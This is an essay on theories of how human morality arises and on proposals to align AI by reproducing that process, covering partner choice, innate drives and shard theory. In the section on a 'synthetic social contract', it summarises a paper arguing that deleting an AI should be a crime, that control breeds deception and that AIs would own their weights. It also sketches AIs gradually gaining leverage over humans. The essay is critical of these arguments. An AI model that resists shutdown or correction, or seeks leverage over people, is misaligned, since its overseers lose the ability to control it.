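# Theories of how human morality arises, and proposals to align AI by copying the process

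## What it means to copy the source of human values

A generative theory of morality tries to explain the process that produces people's moral judgements and motives. It differs from a moral code, which lists what is right and wrong, and from a survey of moral opinion, which records what people believe is right and wrong. Depending on the theory, the source of these judgements and motives is the natural selection of cooperative ancestors, brain circuits that make a friend's smile pleasant, praise and punishment, the teaching and example of other people, or reasoning about what everyone involved could agree to.

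Such theories matter to some people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides that effort into a technical part (how to get a machine to act reliably on values) and a normative part (which values to choose). An alignment target, the thing developers try to align a system to, is an answer to the normative part. Gabriel's candidates include a person's literal instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences revealed by the person's choices, the person's interests, and moral values. The choice of target matters because following literal instructions can produce a result the person did not intend, as happened to King Midas when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold.

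Most targets in practical use are output-based, meaning they consist of things people produce, such as judgements, preferences or behaviour. For example, a developer might collect a million human verdicts on moral cases and train a system to reproduce them. A process-based target is the mechanism by which people form their judgements and motives. A developer with this kind of target builds the mechanism, or something close to it, which then produces the verdicts.

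Quintin Pope is a leading researcher in shard theory, an account of how values form in brains and in artificial neural networks. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, he argued that the best way to align an AI is to have it form values, as far as possible, through the same process that forms human ones. He compared this to copying a painting. A photograph will match the visible colours better than any human copyist can, but a copyist with a brush will also reproduce, at least roughly, the texture of the strokes and the smell of the paint, which no camera records. Someone who knew and could measure every feature that mattered should use the camera. Pope thinks nobody can do this for human values, so it is safer to repeat the process that produced them, which would also reproduce the features nobody had noticed.

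The host, Daniel Filan, objected that a good camera is much easier to get than the skill of painting, and that it gives fine control over whatever it does record. Pope agreed that the analogy breaks down there. He answered that human learning and the training of neural networks are already similar enough for the copying to be feasible. That is a claim about brains, and it needs its own evidence. The analogy has another weakness, because the copyist looks at the finished painting while working. A proposal to copy the process can likewise use human judgements, and most real proposals do, so the two kinds of target are better seen as ends of a range.

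### How developers train language models now

Today's language models are neural networks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training means running examples through the network and adjusting the weights to reduce its mistakes.

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, most of it by people. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model picks up most of its patterns of reasoning at this stage, along with whatever values the text contains. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of material, which turns it from a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and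 declines some requests.

Some fine-tuning shows the model good answers to imitate. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) defines as training in which a reward function rewards or punishes the model according to whether an action brings it closer to its goal. "Reward" here means a number that training teaches the system to obtain more of, or the corresponding signal from brain circuits. It does not imply pleasure. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward is based on people's ratings of the model's answers, usually as predicted by a second model trained on those ratings.

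Written principles can replace many of the ratings. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Constitutional AI does this with a document of principles called a constitution. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against the constitution and rewrites it, and developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. The model then produces new answers, an AI system judges them against the constitution, and developers use those judgements to train the reward model for reinforcement learning.

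Fine-tuning, human feedback and constitutions all sit towards the output end of the range. Levine and colleagues describe the first two as presenting cases paired with judgements, from which the model learns to give the judgement that fits the closest case. A constitution is harder to place because its principles are more general than verdicts on cases, and the model has to work out how they apply. Still, people did the moral thinking that led to the principles, and the model receives the result.

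Critics expect a problem called distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which a system is trained and those in which it is later used. For example, a model may have been trained on thousands of rated answers about borrowing a neighbour's ladder but none about a neighbour's fence in a fire.

### One judgement, explained five ways

A grass fire is moving towards two neighbouring houses. One householder is at home, but the other is away and does not answer the phone. The only way to stop the fire is to break down the absent neighbour's wooden fence before it catches. Most people would probably say that the householder may break it, and each kind of generative theory offers some explanation of why.

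On an evolutionary account, our ancestors who could settle conflicts of interest to everyone's advantage did better than those who could not, and they left more descendants, who inherited the ability to judge such conflicts. Levine, Chater and colleagues report in *Resource-rational contractualism* that biologists, anthropologists, economists and psychologists broadly agree that a principal function of morality is to guide choices among people whose interests differ.

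Theorists of innate drives look for the source of the householder's values in the householder's own brain. An innate drive is a reward or reaction that comes from the genome rather than from learning. For example, people might innately find others' distress unpleasant and their gratitude pleasant. These drives need not include any opinion about fences, because learning can build on them. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the AI safety research centre CHAI, gives the example of a friend's smile, which activates a person's reward circuits and strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit the friend. After enough of these events, the person has a lasting motive of friendship that no gene specified.

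A theory based on learning from reward explains the case by the householder's own history. The householder was scolded for breaking other people's things and thanked for preventing accidents. Each kind of action has acquired a value from its past results, and in the fire the value of preventing a disaster outweighs the negative value of breaking something.

Or the householder may have learned the answer from other people, as a rule that emergencies override property rights. Levine and colleagues note that children learn a community's rules partly through instruction and partly by watching and inferring. Someone who has learned this rule can apply it without any experience of fires.

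Finally, the householder may work out the answer on the spot by asking what the neighbour would have said if the phone call had gone through. The neighbour would rather lose a fence than a house, and so would have said yes. This is contractualist reasoning. Contractualism is the view that right conduct is what the affected parties would agree to under suitable conditions. Psychologists call the imagined negotiation virtual bargaining. The law similarly presumes consent when a doctor operates on an unconscious crash victim. The habit may start early, since young children accept a small harm to a person if it prevents a greater harm to that same person. Levine and colleagues suggest that the children may be tracking what the victim would agree to, but they call the evidence circumstantial, and a child who merely compared the two harms would give the same answer.

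Some of these explanations are compatible. Natural selection explains why people have a capacity for morality at all. Innate drives, reward and teaching explain how a particular person came to have particular motives and rules. Virtual bargaining is a proposal about what happens in the householder's mind while the fire is burning. Selection can favour people who act as if they had struck a bargain, even when nobody reasons about anything, so an evolutionary account and a virtual-bargaining account could both be true of the same judgement.

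The real disputes arise where two theories answer the same question. On how people acquire morality, the dispute is mostly about shares: how much the genome supplies, how much comes from reward and how much from other people. On how the judgement comes about in the moment, the householder might be recalling a rule, acting on the stored value of an action, or imagining the neighbour's consent. These can also be connected, because a rule may be the saved result of an earlier agreement. (Resource-rational contractualism is the theory that people use such saved results in routine cases and imagine the negotiation when a case is unusual and important.)

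These possibilities all permit breaking the fence, so a slightly different case is needed to distinguish them. Suppose the wind turns and the fire now threatens only the householder's own home. The rule "you may break a fence to stop a fire" still permits breaking it. But in the imagined phone call, the neighbour would now lose a fence and gain nothing, so the answer may well depend on an offer to pay for it. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) built experiments on this principle in *When rules are over-ruled*. In one of their stories, a stranger offers a man a million dollars to paint his neighbour's house blue, a case odd enough that participants could not just recall a similar one they had already judged.

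### Four things an engineer could copy

"Copying the process" could mean any of four projects, and they have little in common as engineering.

An engineer could copy the selection pressure by placing a population of artificial agents in a simulated social world, scoring how each behaves over its whole lifetime, keeping the ones that do best, varying them and repeating the process. The engineer designs the world and the test of success and lets the agents' motives emerge. Gabriel points out that if the test is which agents are the most moral, someone must already know how to rank agents morally. If the test is plain survival, a badly designed world could produce a population of skilled cheats. *Against Coercion* (2026) allows that AI could "naturally" arrive at something like the human moral sense, provided that its evolution is relevantly similar to ours, which is a demanding condition.

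Copying the reward signals starts at a later stage. The engineer finds out what the brain's innate circuits reward, writes code that rewards the same things, and lets a learning system build its values from those rewards. The neuroscience is hard, and so is building the detectors, because code that penalises another's distress has to recognise distress even when someone hides it, and tell real distress from faked.

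The upbringing is a third candidate. The engineer can keep the learning machinery as it is and change what it learns from. Aydin and colleagues propose using existing models to rewrite pre-training text as the experience of a single "I", who reads *Moby Dick*, talks with teachers and a kindly grandfather, and meets simple ideas about honesty before hard dilemmas. The paper is a sketch without experiments, and its stated aim is to give food for thought.

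The reasoning procedure is the easiest of the four to try, because it doesn't require recreating any history. The engineer writes down the steps, such as listing the people affected, listing the possible actions and simulating what those people would agree to. The engineer then instructs a model to follow the steps or trains it on worked examples. This leaves out motive. A model can correctly conclude that the neighbour would consent without having any tendency to care about the neighbour, and a generative theory is supposed to explain the caring as well. Work on selection, rewards or upbringing tries to produce motives, but gives engineers much less control over which ones appear.

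Turing (1950) described versions of all four in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He estimated that sixty programmers might take fifty years to write an adult mind by hand, so he proposed writing a child's mind and educating it. He hoped a child's mind would be easy to program because he thought a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." The experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it.

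He also described learning by reward and punishment much as it is described today. Punishment makes the events just before it less likely to recur, and reward makes them more likely. He had tried this on his own machine and taught it "a few things". But he thought it could be only part of teaching, because a pupil with no other channel receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. So the machine would also need language, and perhaps built-in logic to turn a teacher's statements into actions. He also warned that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was happening inside the pupil.

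Turing wanted to make a machine intelligent, and his paper has no plan for making it good, though others have since drawn lessons about that from it. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) compare his child machine with the current training pipeline. They find that the learning part has become practical at scale, but that the order differs from the education he pictured, since models acquire broad abilities first and developers strengthen the desired behaviour later. Turing also bet that a child's brain starts out like a mostly blank notebook. If the genome supplies much of our social motivation, an engineer who copies only the education leaves out part of what makes it work on children.

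### The robustness claim

The main practical argument for copying the process is that it would work better than copying answers in situations for which nobody supplied answers. A model might be trained on many rated answers about neighbours' property, nearly all of them saying to leave it alone without permission. In the fire example, the most similar of these cases suggest the wrong answer. A system that works out what the neighbour would accept does not need a similar case. Levine and colleagues found such a pattern when they told language models either to apply familiar rules or to simulate a bargain, and the models applying rules did badly on cases the rules were not made for. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers had defined the correct answer as the one a bargain would give.

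The fence example makes the advantage of copying the process look more certain than it is. A model trained on a large share of what people have written has seen many examples involving fires and broken fences, and it may have learned something close to the reasoning behind people's answers. If so, copying the answers would already copy much of the process, and copying the process directly would have an advantage only in situations unlike anything in the text. How often this happens is an empirical question.

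"Better" also has two meanings here: closer to what people would judge if they faced the new situation, or closer to what is right. Gabriel stresses that these differ because people can be mistaken, so no study of what they do or believe settles what an AI ought to do. A faithful copy of the human process has a natural advantage in the first sense, but it also reproduces any flaws that lead people away from what is right.

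## Natural selection for cooperation

Natural selection preserves traits that help organisms leave descendants. A conscience seems to hinder this, since it makes people share food, admit faults and pass up safe chances to cheat. An evolutionary theory of morality has to explain what benefit outweighs these losses.

Biologists have long had two partial explanations for how natural selection can favor cooperation. William Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping relatives can spread if the number of extra offspring the relative has, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the number the helper loses. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so the sibling must gain more than twice as many offspring as the helper loses. Robert Trivers added reciprocity in 1971, arguing that selection can favor helping a non-relative if the two will meet again and each can stop helping if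 the other cheats.

Neither answer explains fairness. Parental love makes people favour their own children over everyone else's. Reciprocity has a less obvious problem, which is central to the argument of *A mutualistic approach to morality* (Baumard, André and Sperber, 2013). If two partners can cooperate only with each other, nearly any division of the proceeds leaves both better off than not cooperating, so nearly any division can be stable, including a grossly unequal one.

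### What changes when people can leave

Baumard and colleagues' theory assumes that people can choose whom they cooperate with. Someone who offers poor terms loses partners to people who offer better ones, so over many generations natural selection favors people who share fairly. A calculation shows why the terms should settle near an equal split.

Suppose two hunters can produce 10 units of meat together, and one of them proposes how to divide it. If the other has no alternative, she gains by accepting any share above zero, so the proposer can keep almost all of it.

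Now suppose she can leave and find another partner, which costs her *c* units in lost time. In the new partnership she has an even chance of being the one who proposes. If the usual offer is *y*, she will keep 10 − *y* half the time and receive *y* the other half, so leaving is worth

½(10 − *y*) + ½*y* − *c* = 5 − *c*.

The usual offer, *y*, cancels out because she is as likely to make it as to receive it. She will therefore refuse anything below 5 − *c*, and the proposer has no reason to offer more. If changing partners costs 0.2, the split is 5.2 to 4.8; if it costs 2, the split is 7 to 3. At a cost of 5 or more, she gains nothing by leaving, so the proposer again takes almost everything.

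This is a simplified form of a model that André and Baumard published in 2011, in which offers approached one half as the cost of switching approached zero. The even chance of proposing matters as much as the freedom to leave. If she could never be the one to propose, another partner would only make her the same offer, and she would lose *c* by switching. The partners' opportunities outside the partnership have to be equal, while their strength within it matters much less.

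In a note to their reply to critics, Baumard and colleagues add that this equality of position exists only within a species. A cleaner fish that bites its customers, instead of just eating their parasites, will lose them to other cleaners. But a cleaner cannot take the customer's role, so the theory does not predict fair shares between the two. The note is about fish and fungi, but its reasoning also weakens the hope that humans and AI systems will reach fair terms by the same route.

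Contributions need not be equal. If one hunter puts in three units of effort and the other puts in one, the first should get 7.5 of the 10 under the theory. If he got less, he would do better taking the one-unit role in three other partnerships. A talented hunter also gets more, because she makes any party she joins more productive and so has better offers elsewhere. According to the paper, the case of unequal contributions still needed a formal proof.

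People often divide things according to what each person contributed. In a 2002 experiment by Cherry and colleagues, participants decided how much of a sum to give to an anonymous stranger. When the experimenters handed them $10, 19% gave nothing, but when they had earned the $10 in a quiz, 79% gave nothing, presumably because they thought the money was theirs. Among the Efe of central Africa, the hunter who shoots the first arrow gets an average of 36% of the meat, the owner of the dog gets 21%, and the hunter who shoots the second arrow gets 9%.

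Such findings show what people think is fair today, but they cannot show that partner choice produced the sense of fairness, because a culture that taught children to reward contributions would produce the same findings. The historical argument relies on present-day hunter-gatherers as a stand-in for our ancestors. The Hadza of Tanzania move camp so readily that a quarrel may end without either side acknowledging it. Among the Chenchu of India, a troublesome man usually has two or three other groups he could join, but if his reputation is bad enough, none of them will accept him.

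### From fair behaviour to a fair motive

A selfish person who calculates well would also offer 5 and 5, so nothing so far requires anyone to care about fairness. Baumard and colleagues therefore add a second step, in which people choose partners for their motives as well as their past conduct. They imagine two candidates with equally good records. Bob respects other people's interests when it benefits him, while Ann does so because she values it. Ann is the safer choice because Bob will have no reason to respect his partner's interests when no one is watching.

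This only works if people can tell Ann from Bob. The authors argue that they often can, because small details of behavior reveal motives. In an experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, participants judged a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital $1 million. They approved most when he chose the boy quickly, and were outraged when he hesitated, even if he chose the boy in the end. A calculating person has to get every such detail right, and a single mistake can become gossip. The authors conclude that the most efficient way to seem like a good partner over a lifetime may be to be one. They say little about the psychological mechanism behind the motive, though a liking for approval or distress at others' pain might be part of it.

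In a commentary printed with the article, the economist Herbert Gintis objects that if faking morality had been advantageous, people would have evolved to fake it well. He argues that humans first evolved the ability to absorb norms because it helped them as individuals, for example by making them patient enough to learn a skill. Societies then used the same ability to instil concern for others. This is a serious alternative because it attributes most moral content to upbringing rather than genes. The second step also depends on how good people were at detecting fakes and how much being caught harmed the faker, and the societies in question left no record of either.

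Another commentary shows that a fair result can arise with little motive to be fair. Bshary and Raihani, who study cleaner fish, report that visiting fish at 12 cleaning stations jolted two or three times every 100 seconds, a sign that the cleaner had bitten them. Each fish has probably learned what benefits it, although the cleaners look as if they had agreed on an acceptable amount of cheating. Baumard and colleagues reply that these fish play one game all their lives, whereas humans cooperate in an open-ended variety of ways and so benefit from looking for partners with a general disposition to be fair. If that is right, engineers who select artificial agents in a single game should expect agents that, like the fish, produce fair results in that game without being generally disposed to be fair.

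Selection might also favor more cooperation than mutual benefit requires. *Competitive morality* (Roberts, 2013) argues that mutual benefit explains only part of morality, and that people may strategically invest in good conduct to become more desirable partners. Baumard and colleagues largely accept this. They say that when potential partners differ in generosity, people benefit from choosing the most generous, which creates pressure for ever more cooperation.

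### Luck and power

The economists Cappelen and Tungodden object that if partners receive what they are worth to each other, they should also be rewarded for luck. They cite experiments in which participants produced goods that then sold at a randomly chosen price. Some people divided the money equally and some in proportion to what each had produced, but 20 to 30% thought it fair for people to keep whatever they had earned, luck included. They argue that partner choice should have made everyone think like this last group, since a lucky partner contributes as much as a hard-working one.

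Baumard and colleagues reply that everyone has the same sense of fairness but that players can interpret an artificial game in different ways. A player who sees it as a shared enterprise divides equally, one who sees it as a joint venture rewards work, and one who sees it as a market accepts the price. That may be true, but it makes the theory much less predictive, because nearly any division is fair under some interpretation. It also doesn't explain why luck would make no difference to the evolutionary mechanism itself.

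Their reply to another critic, Peter DeScioli, suggests a better answer. DeScioli points out that people think it unfair to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm, even though the storm has improved the shop's bargaining position. They reply that a shop and its customers deal with each other for years. The shop has the upper hand after a storm and the customers have it after a dry winter, so both do better with partners they can trust not to exploit a temporary advantage. The same reasoning could apply to luck, because good and bad luck roughly cancel out over many dealings and partners who agree to ignore it lose little.

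Lasting inequality is harder to explain away because it does not cancel out. The philosopher Francesco Guala argues that effort and talent are only two sources of bargaining power, alongside physical strength, wealth and membership of a coalition. Foragers could walk away from a bully, but settled farmers gradually displaced foragers from about 10,000 BC. Farming later made states possible. These grew up on fertile land surrounded by arid land, which made leaving difficult, and their moralities justified caste and absolute rule. Guala thinks humans evolved a general capacity to make and follow norms, that these norms tend to reflect who has power, and that the capacity produces the morality of mutual benefit among near equals.

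A calculation from bargaining theory supports him. *Moral cognition as a Nash product maximizer* (André, Debove and colleagues, 2022) builds a later version of the theory on the premise that selection favours people who appear to be good cooperative investments. The Nash product is one party's gain over having no deal, multiplied by the other's. When two people with nothing to fall back on divide 10, the product is largest if each gets 5. If one of them could get 8 elsewhere and the other nothing, it is largest if the first gets 9 and the second gets 1.

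Baumard and colleagues reply to Guala that people in hierarchical societies mostly take the hierarchy for granted and apply fairness within it, judging one master fairer than another. When they judge the hierarchy itself, as revolutionaries did in France and Russia, they often find it unfair. Of the three, André and Baumard want to explain as many norms as possible in terms of fairness, while Sperber suspects that norms of rank come from a separate evolved sense of hierarchy and are not properly moral. On either view, a sense of fairness can coexist with slavery for centuries.

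### Rival accounts of what morality is for

In theories of group selection, altruism is central to morality. Groups with many members willing to make sacrifices outlast groups without them, even if the altruists do worse than their selfish neighbours. Baumard and colleagues argue that this process should produce people who maximise the welfare of their group. But studies find that people often refuse to sacrifice one life to save several, and prefer a poorer but fairer society to a richer, less fair one.

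Other evidence fits group selection better. In games where players can pay into a common pot, a minority keep paying whatever the others do, which is not what we would expect from people who want a fair deal. People also respond to wrongdoing mainly with anger. Cova, Deonna and Sander point out that anger motivates punishment, whereas a species that dealt with cheats by leaving them should feel mostly contempt. Baumard and colleagues reply that anger is an older emotion for deterring attacks, and that the moral emotion is outrage. They admit that anger and outrage usually occur together, which makes the distinction hard to test.

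Oliver Scott Curry's broader theory of morality-as-cooperation treats morality as a collection of solutions to different problems of cooperation. It predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting others' property. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for moral judgements of these behaviours in ethnographic records of 60 societies. People judged the behaviour favourably in 961 of the 962 cases found. Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral Universals*, used software to count morally relevant words in records of 256 societies, and again found most of the seven in most societies.

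This is good evidence that approval of cooperation is very widespread, but weaker evidence that morality *is* cooperation, because a search for seven cooperative behaviours will miss food taboos and rules of sexual purity. It also doesn't show whether the approval comes from genes or culture, since any society that lasts long enough to be studied has probably had to teach its members to cooperate.

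*A Solution to the Mysteries of Morality* (DeScioli and Kurzban, 2013) argues that moral judgement evolved to help bystanders to a quarrel choose the side that everyone else will choose. If they all back their own friends, the fight grows. If they all back the stronger party, they create a tyrant. But if they all turn against whoever broke a known rule, most of them end up on the same side and the fight is short. The theory predicts that people will judge actions more than consequences, and that the rules can vary widely as long as everyone knows them.

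In *Hamilton vs. Kant*, Kurzban, DeScioli and Fein (2012) tested whether the rule against killing exists to protect family and friends by asking 1,290 people whether they would kill one person to save five. If it does, people should follow the rule most strictly when those involved are their brothers. But participants were more willing to kill one brother to save five brothers than one stranger to save five strangers. Concern for kin seems to weaken adherence to the moral rule, which is difficult to explain with theories that derive morality from altruism, but less difficult with partner choice, which does not derive it from altruism.

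Coordination does not easily explain why people consider some unequal splits fair. DeScioli suggests that people may settle on equal splits simply because they stand out as easy to agree on. Baumard and colleagues reply that when contributions are unequal, the fair split is unequal too. It is hard to see why a split of 7.5 and 2.5 would stand out unless people already thought it was fair.

### Evolution as a definition of human values

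The simplest way for an engineer to use these theories is to describe the values an AI should learn. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, assumes that developers have already built an AI that has the goal of learning human values, and discusses how they should define "human values" for it. The best-known definition is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Nobody knows whether that extrapolation would converge on a single result. The proposal instead defines human values as the preferences about outcomes that result from human evolution, including the compromises that let people live in groups.

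This target is only partly process-based, because the AI would study what evolution produced rather than repeat the process. Knowing the process still helps explain how evolved traits can go wrong. For example, evolution explains both why people crave sugar and why the craving now harms them.

The post acknowledges that the definition leaves a lot open. Evolved intuitions rank some outcomes clearly (human extinction is very bad) but don't rank many others, so many different goals for an AI would be compatible with them. The post describes much of the field as "plausible just-so-hypotheses", which the AI would have to improve on. When the AI must choose between serving a harmful craving and serving the preference people would have on reflection, the post suggests an answer that is again close to extrapolated volition.

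A commenter objects, more damagingly, that evolution also gave people tribal loyalty and a taste for dominance. The author replies that the definition covers what the great majority of people share, and that fairness includes everyone now that society spans the globe. But the great majority also share tribal loyalty, so the author needs a further standard to prefer universal fairness, and evolutionary psychology does not supply one.

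### A contract with machines

The LessWrong post also concludes that people should give AI systems no moral weight, because humans evolved to bargain with beings whose motives they could not choose, whereas developers can choose an AI's motives. *Against Coercion*, the November 2026 paper on whether AI might evolve its own moral sense, concludes the opposite. It argues that advanced systems will be agents with their own aims, that controlling them will only teach them to deceive, and that humans should offer them a "synthetic social contract". Under this contract, deleting such a system would be a crime, and the system would own its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist. In return, it would pay taxes, be subject to the law and contribute to the economy.

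Much of the disagreement is about whether developers can reliably set an AI's motives. If they can, they don't need to bargain with it. Otherwise, the question is why a much stronger AI would keep its side of the bargain.

*Against Coercion* gives several reasons for an AI to avoid open conflict with people. The AI would depend on people for electricity, chips and working institutions. There would be many AIs, with an interest in stopping any one of them from seizing power. War would be risky even for the likely winner. But the hunters' arithmetic shows that a party can lose nearly everything without open conflict. As machines learn to run the power stations and chip factories, they need people less and people need them more, so the split can shift from 5 and 5 towards 9 and 1 in the machines' favour while the contract remains in force. AIs of similar strength might well treat each other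 fairly, but partner choice gives them no reason to offer the same terms to a partner they can do without.

Another argument in the paper does not depend on the balance of power. It uses a hypothetical "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop people from caring about babies. Nearly everyone would refuse it, even for a reward and with no risk of punishment, because they care about babies now. Similarly, an AI that really cared about people could refuse to delete that part of itself. This seems right, but it only explains how an AI might keep a moral motive it already has, and the difficulty is producing that motive.

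### Evolving motives in simulation

A few researchers have tried to produce cooperation by selection. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) uses simulated agents in two simple games. In one, apples grow only if some agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. In the other, apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many. In both, each agent does best by picking apples while the others hold back, but if none of them holds back, the food runs out.

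Each agent learned during its lifetime by reinforcement learning. It was rewarded for the apples it collected and also received an internal reward, which a small neural network calculated from how all the players were doing. Between generations, selection adjusted that network according to the apples collected. The agents thus evolved what to find rewarding and then learned how to get it, roughly as people have innate drives and learn how to satisfy them.

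When each agent had its own internal reward and the researchers grouped agents at random, cooperation did poorly because selfish agents lived off the others. It did better when the researchers grouped cooperative agents together. It also did well in random groups when all the members shared one internal reward network, which the researchers selected based on the group's total harvest. This last arrangement is group selection imposed by the researchers.

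The agents could not choose whom they played with, so the experiment did not test partner choice. They also had no language and could not gossip about cheats. Their "concern" for others was a response to other players' scores in a single game, which is close to the situation of the cleaner fish. Baumard and colleagues cite a 2008 simulation by Chiang in which agents chose their partners and fair offers emerged, but those agents had no internal rewards that could evolve. An experiment with both partner choice and evolving internal rewards would test more directly whether partner choice can turn fair behaviour into a fair motive.

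Later work uses language models, and selection usually acts on written strategies. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had models play a game in which they could donate to one another, kept the most successful half of each generation, and let newcomers see the survivors' strategies. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more cooperative than populations of GPT-4o agents under the same rules. Selection acted on dispositions the models had already acquired in training, and those dispositions strongly influenced how cooperative each population became.

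## Innate social drives and the values learned from them

Partner choice may explain why natural selection favoured people who care about fairness. But selection acts on genes, and genes can only produce such people by building a mechanism in the brain that makes them care. On one influential view, this mechanism is a small set of innate drives, from which each person learns values over a lifetime.

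Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, gives a detailed version of this view in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (last revised in 2025). He divides the brain into a learning system and a steering system. The learning system, which includes the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer), starts with little knowledge and builds a model of the world by learning to predict sensory input. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of genetically specified circuits that regulate the body and send rewards to the learning system. For example, one group of neurons in the hypothalamus seems to respond to undernourishment by producing hunger, rewarding the cortex for getting food, slowing growth and reducing fertility. Byrnes expects similar groups to underlie social drives, since rodent studies have found hypothalamic neurons that control innate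 social reactions.

### How a fixed circuit could respond to a learned idea

A hunger circuit can respond to blood chemistry, but a social circuit has to respond to facts like "my friend is hurt". Each person has to learn the concept of a particular friend, and the neurons that represent it differ from one brain to another, so the genome cannot specify a connection between those neurons and a distress circuit. Learning alone cannot make the connection either, because a learning system needs some signal of when it is right. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

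Imprinting in goslings may solve a simple version of this problem. A gosling follows whatever suitable object it sees 13 to 16 hours after hatching, which is normally its mother but can be a boot. Byrnes suggests that a crude innate detector responds to something roughly mother-like and trains a second detector to recognize it. The training stops after those few hours, and the learned detector then controls a reward for staying close. The genome has to specify only the crude detector, the time window and the path from the learned detector to the reward. Byrnes offers this as an exercise in thinking about such circuits and has not checked it closely against research on geese.

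An experiment on rats provides better evidence that innate circuits can use learned knowledge. Quintin Pope described it in his podcast interview with Filan (2023). The rats had learned to avoid a device that sprayed very salty water into their mouths. The experimenters then injected them with a chemical that imitates severe salt deprivation, and the rats immediately went to the device and tried to get salt water out of it, although no reward had taught them to. Pope's explanation, which he credits to Byrnes, is that the taste of salt had trained a predictor of salt, which linked the rats' knowledge of the device to a signal that innate circuits could use. When the body seemed to lack salt, those circuits made whatever predicted salt attractive.

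No sense organ detects a friend's pain the way a rat's tongue detects salt, so Byrnes proposes that the brain uses its own reactions. Over a lifetime, part of the brain learns which patterns of activity should produce a cringe, including the pattern that means "a punch is landing in my stomach". The pattern for "a punch is landing in his stomach" partly overlaps with it, so seeing someone else get punched sends a weaker cringe signal to the steering system. Byrnes calls this signal a transient empathetic simulation. A fixed circuit could combine it with other information, such as whether a person is in view and how much one likes that person, to produce a reward or a penalty.

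The simulation is quick and involuntary, and it does not necessarily lead to kindness. In envy, signs of another person's happiness cause displeasure, and in schadenfreude, signs of their suffering cause pleasure. A machine could therefore sense other people's feelings perfectly and still be cruel.

Byrnes gives three reasons to believe in the mechanism. It fits introspection, since people feel proudest at the moment they imagine a friend being impressed. The overlap would also arise without any special design. Finally, he cannot think of another way to build most social instincts, though this is weak evidence because he may have missed one. He presents the circuits as hypotheses, and the rest of his work on social drives depends on them.

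### Shard theory

Pope and Alex Turner published shard theory in 2022. According to CHAI, where Turner was working, its central idea is that values are influences on decisions and become active in particular contexts. Pope and Turner call these influences shards. A shard for juice can form the same way a motive of friendship grows from a friend's smile. A baby who tastes juice becomes more likely to reach for the pouch, then learns to crawl towards it, and later to work out where it might be. By then the baby has a shard for juice, which becomes active when juice is near or comes to mind.

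Pope compares reward to a chisel because it shapes people's values, but people do not usually end up wanting reward itself. An adult has many learned values, or "shards", including ones about friends and promises, and they compete to influence each plan.

Pope and Turner think the genome cannot specify most of these values directly because of the symbol grounding problem. It can specify reflexes, a reward for sugar and a tendency to look at faces. Pope thinks it may also be able to detect broad patterns of brain activity, such as those that go with awe or anger. If this is right, an engineer has much less to copy than the full list of human values. Byrnes guesses that describing the innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while describing an adult's likes and desires would take millions or billions.

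Whether the copying would work depends partly on whether brains and artificial neural networks learn in similar ways, as Pope claims. His most direct evidence is that researchers can predict recordings of the brain's language areas from the internal activity of a language model reading the same text, using only a linear formula. He also argues that both kinds of learning are noisy, which should favour solutions that still work after small random changes. When Pope argued that how a network generalises depends largely on its data, Filan replied that brains and language models learn from very different data, so by that argument they might turn out quite different. Pope partly agreed, but pointed out that models trained only on text and models trained only on images develop similar internal structures in some respects.

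That is some evidence that different learners come to represent the world in similar ways. It is much weaker evidence that they come to want similar things, because wants depend on rewards as well as data. Another of Pope's examples has the same problem. He infers that human values are surprisingly easy to learn because blind people have much the same morality as sighted people, despite learning from very different sensory data. But blind people have human reward circuits and grow up among other people. The example suggests that people can develop morality without a major sense, which would not help an AI that lacked the rewards.

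Reward also accounts for only part of human learning. People imitate others from infancy, and their long-term plans are guided largely by what others have told or shown them. They can also direct their attention deliberately, as when a dieter sees a sweet shop, remembers a doctor's advice and walks past. Shard theorists can answer that "be healthy" is itself a shard, and that shards respond to thoughts as well as sights. This is a fair account of the dieter's conflict, which either side may win, but it doesn't explain how the doctor's advice became a motive, since a reward need not have followed it.

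### What heredity shows

In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that shard theory comes too close to treating the newborn mind as a blank slate. Behaviour geneticists study twins and adopted children to estimate heritability, the share of a trait's variation in a population that is due to genetic differences. Miller cites a review of 17,804 traits in which the average heritability was 49%, and he puts the heritability of political values at about 40%. Heritability often rises as children grow up, whereas Miller would expect it to fall if genes supplied a few simple rewards at birth and children learned the rest from experience.

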